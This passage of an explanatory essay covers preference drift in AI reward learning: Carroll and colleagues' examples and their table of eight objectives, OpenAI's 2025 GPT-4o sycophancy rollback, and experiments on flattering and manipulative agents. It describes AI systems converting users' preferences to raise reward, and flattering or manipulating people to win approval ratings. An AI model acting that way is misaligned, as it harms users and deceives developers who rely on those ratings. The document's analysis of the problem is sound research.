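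In one of their examples, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob at first values being shown one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values the next one at +100. If the system does nothing, he returns to his original state. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0. If the system shows Bob a theory at every step and he rates each one when he sees it, his ratings add up to −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. A system that maximizes this sum over three or more steps therefore does best by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keeping him one.

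No policy is best according to both versions of Bob. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding what the system should maximize in such cases:

| Rule | What the system maximizes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step's value to the person at that step | It converts Bob |
| Final reward | The value of all steps to the person at the end | It converts Bob even if there is only one step |
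| Initial reward | The value of all steps to the person at the start | If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps him one |
| Natural shifts reward | The value to the person as they would have become without the system | It gives up on helping people improve on that path, and can still influence them |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave the path of preferences unchanged | Often only doing nothing qualifies |
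| Myopic reward | The value of the next step alone | It still chooses clickbait |
| Privileged reward | The value according to one reward function that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to choose it, and the person may still end up with other preferences |
| ParetoUD | A policy that every version of the person finds at least as good as doing nothing, and that no other such policy improves on for one version without costing another | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

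Following the third rule can also change the preferences it is meant to satisfy. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves his initial wishes encourages him to become one, but he then dislikes being a poet.

Shortening the period over which the system plans removes influence that takes many steps or is rewarded slowly, such as Bob's conversion, but it does not solve the problem. Clickbait is rewarded immediately, and only a system that plans further ahead would account for the trust that clickbait loses.

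Carroll and colleagues consider the usual training on human comparisons closest to the final reward rule, because annotators judge a response after reading it. A policy can therefore get a higher reward by flattering annotators, using an authoritative tone, or hiding information. Periodically retraining the reward model may not help, because people whose preferences the system has already shaped may confirm those preferences. The stable estimate of 88% in the first example is a case of this.

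The examples are deliberately simple and use invented numbers. They show that each rule can fail, but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also assume that everyone's reward functions, and how those functions change, are known. Without that knowledge, the choice would be even harder.

### Which preferences should count?

Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure alone sometimes cannot identify the right objective. In the first example, it seems natural to aim for the 73% who would choose A without any influence, and Bob's original preferences also seem the right ones to respect. If the system offered piano lessons instead of conspiracy theories, to somebody who dislikes practising at first and later loves it, many people would want it to go ahead, even though all the numbers could stay the same.

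Original preferences are also hard to define. Several of the eight rules compare the system with one that does nothing, but people's preferences would have changed anyway, sometimes for the better. If someone has used AI systems for years, there may be no record of what they wanted before they started.

Later preferences have a different weakness, because the system may have produced them. A person can come to prefer A because the system gave good reasons for it or because A was all it offered, and their choices look the same either way. Asking people whether they endorse the way their preferences changed would add some information, although the system could have influenced those answers too. Carroll and colleagues note that their framework cannot directly represent such judgements.

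The ParetoUD rule is still useful as a test. If people prefer having a system to not having it, both before and after exposure, developers can deploy it without deciding which judgement counts. If the two judgements differ, developers have to choose between them, and by refitting the reward model to the latest ratings they choose the judgement of people the system has already changed. Recording preferences before exposure would at least let developers see the disagreement.

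### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

A case from 2025 shows how user ratings can mislead a developer within days. On April 24 and 25, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By April 27, the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

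OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial separately, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user ratings can favour agreeable responses.

The checks before release did not prevent this. Offline tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but no deployment test measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model based on the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

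The user trial measured reactions to the new model's own outputs. With this kind of data, the bank would have seen its errors after deployment. Here the data was misleading because the fault was in using approval as the measure.

The case is weaker evidence of preference drift. The episode lasted less than a week, and a longstanding taste for agreement would explain it as well as a change in preferences would. But *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, says the company relied too much on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. OpenAI said it would instead give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which should help with flattery that people later regret. By Carroll and colleagues' argument, though, optimizing for the longer term can also reward slower kinds of influence.

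### Experiments on exposure to AI

Controlled experiments support OpenAI's view that people reward agreement. In two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic responses 9% higher in quality than other responses and said they were 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions.

Exposure can also change opinions. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which sycophantic conversations about politics made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and sycophantic AI made people more confident in their own side of a personal conflict. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) asked people to rate the options in a decision before and after talking to an AI agent. People who talked to agents designed to manipulate them came to rate the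 best option lower and harmful options higher. Yet they rated those agents about the same as other participants rated a neutral agent on qualities such as informativeness, so a developer who collected only those ratings would have seen no sign of the manipulation.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the longest of these experiments to track ratings, which found that people's ratings of a model can fall as they use it. The experiment randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a language model that differed in how warmly and personally they behaved. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. After the first session, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold and formal ones. By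 the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. Ratings of helpfulness hardly differed between the versions throughout the month.

In terms of the first example, k was negative for engagement and close to zero for helpfulness. As Kirk and colleagues point out, a reward model fitted to first impressions would therefore overestimate how engaging people find a warm model in the long run. Refitting it to later ratings would correct the estimate but miss another effect. Participants with the warm versions felt about 6 points sadder on average when conversations ended. This sadness grew over the month, mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. So people came to enjoy the warm versions less while becoming more attached to them, and it is unclear which change a reward model should reflect.

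Exposure can also change who uses a system, and so who rates it. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to a five-minute conversation with one or the other. Only people who had chosen the AI rated its support as better than a human's. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it again, even if they had originally asked for a human. A developer who learns only from people who chose the system would overestimate how much everyone else likes it, and that group may grow as more people talk to the system.

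Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day study with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to an AI every day. Their preferences moved towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations became personal. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), which includes a three-week study with 12 sessions, suggests that this shift may happen partly because agreeable AI makes talking to people feel like more work.

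What people say they want from AI in general seems more stable. In 2023, *PRISM* asked participants to describe how an AI model should behave. About 22 months later, *PRISM-X* (2026) showed 530 of them their own descriptions, and 92% agreed that these still represented their preferences. This is some evidence against rapid drift, but people may be inclined to stand by an earlier answer when they see it. They can also keep the same general principles, such as wanting honest answers, while exposure changes which answers strike them as honest. And without a comparison group that avoided AI for those 22 months, we cannot tell how much of the agreement or change was due to the systems people had used.
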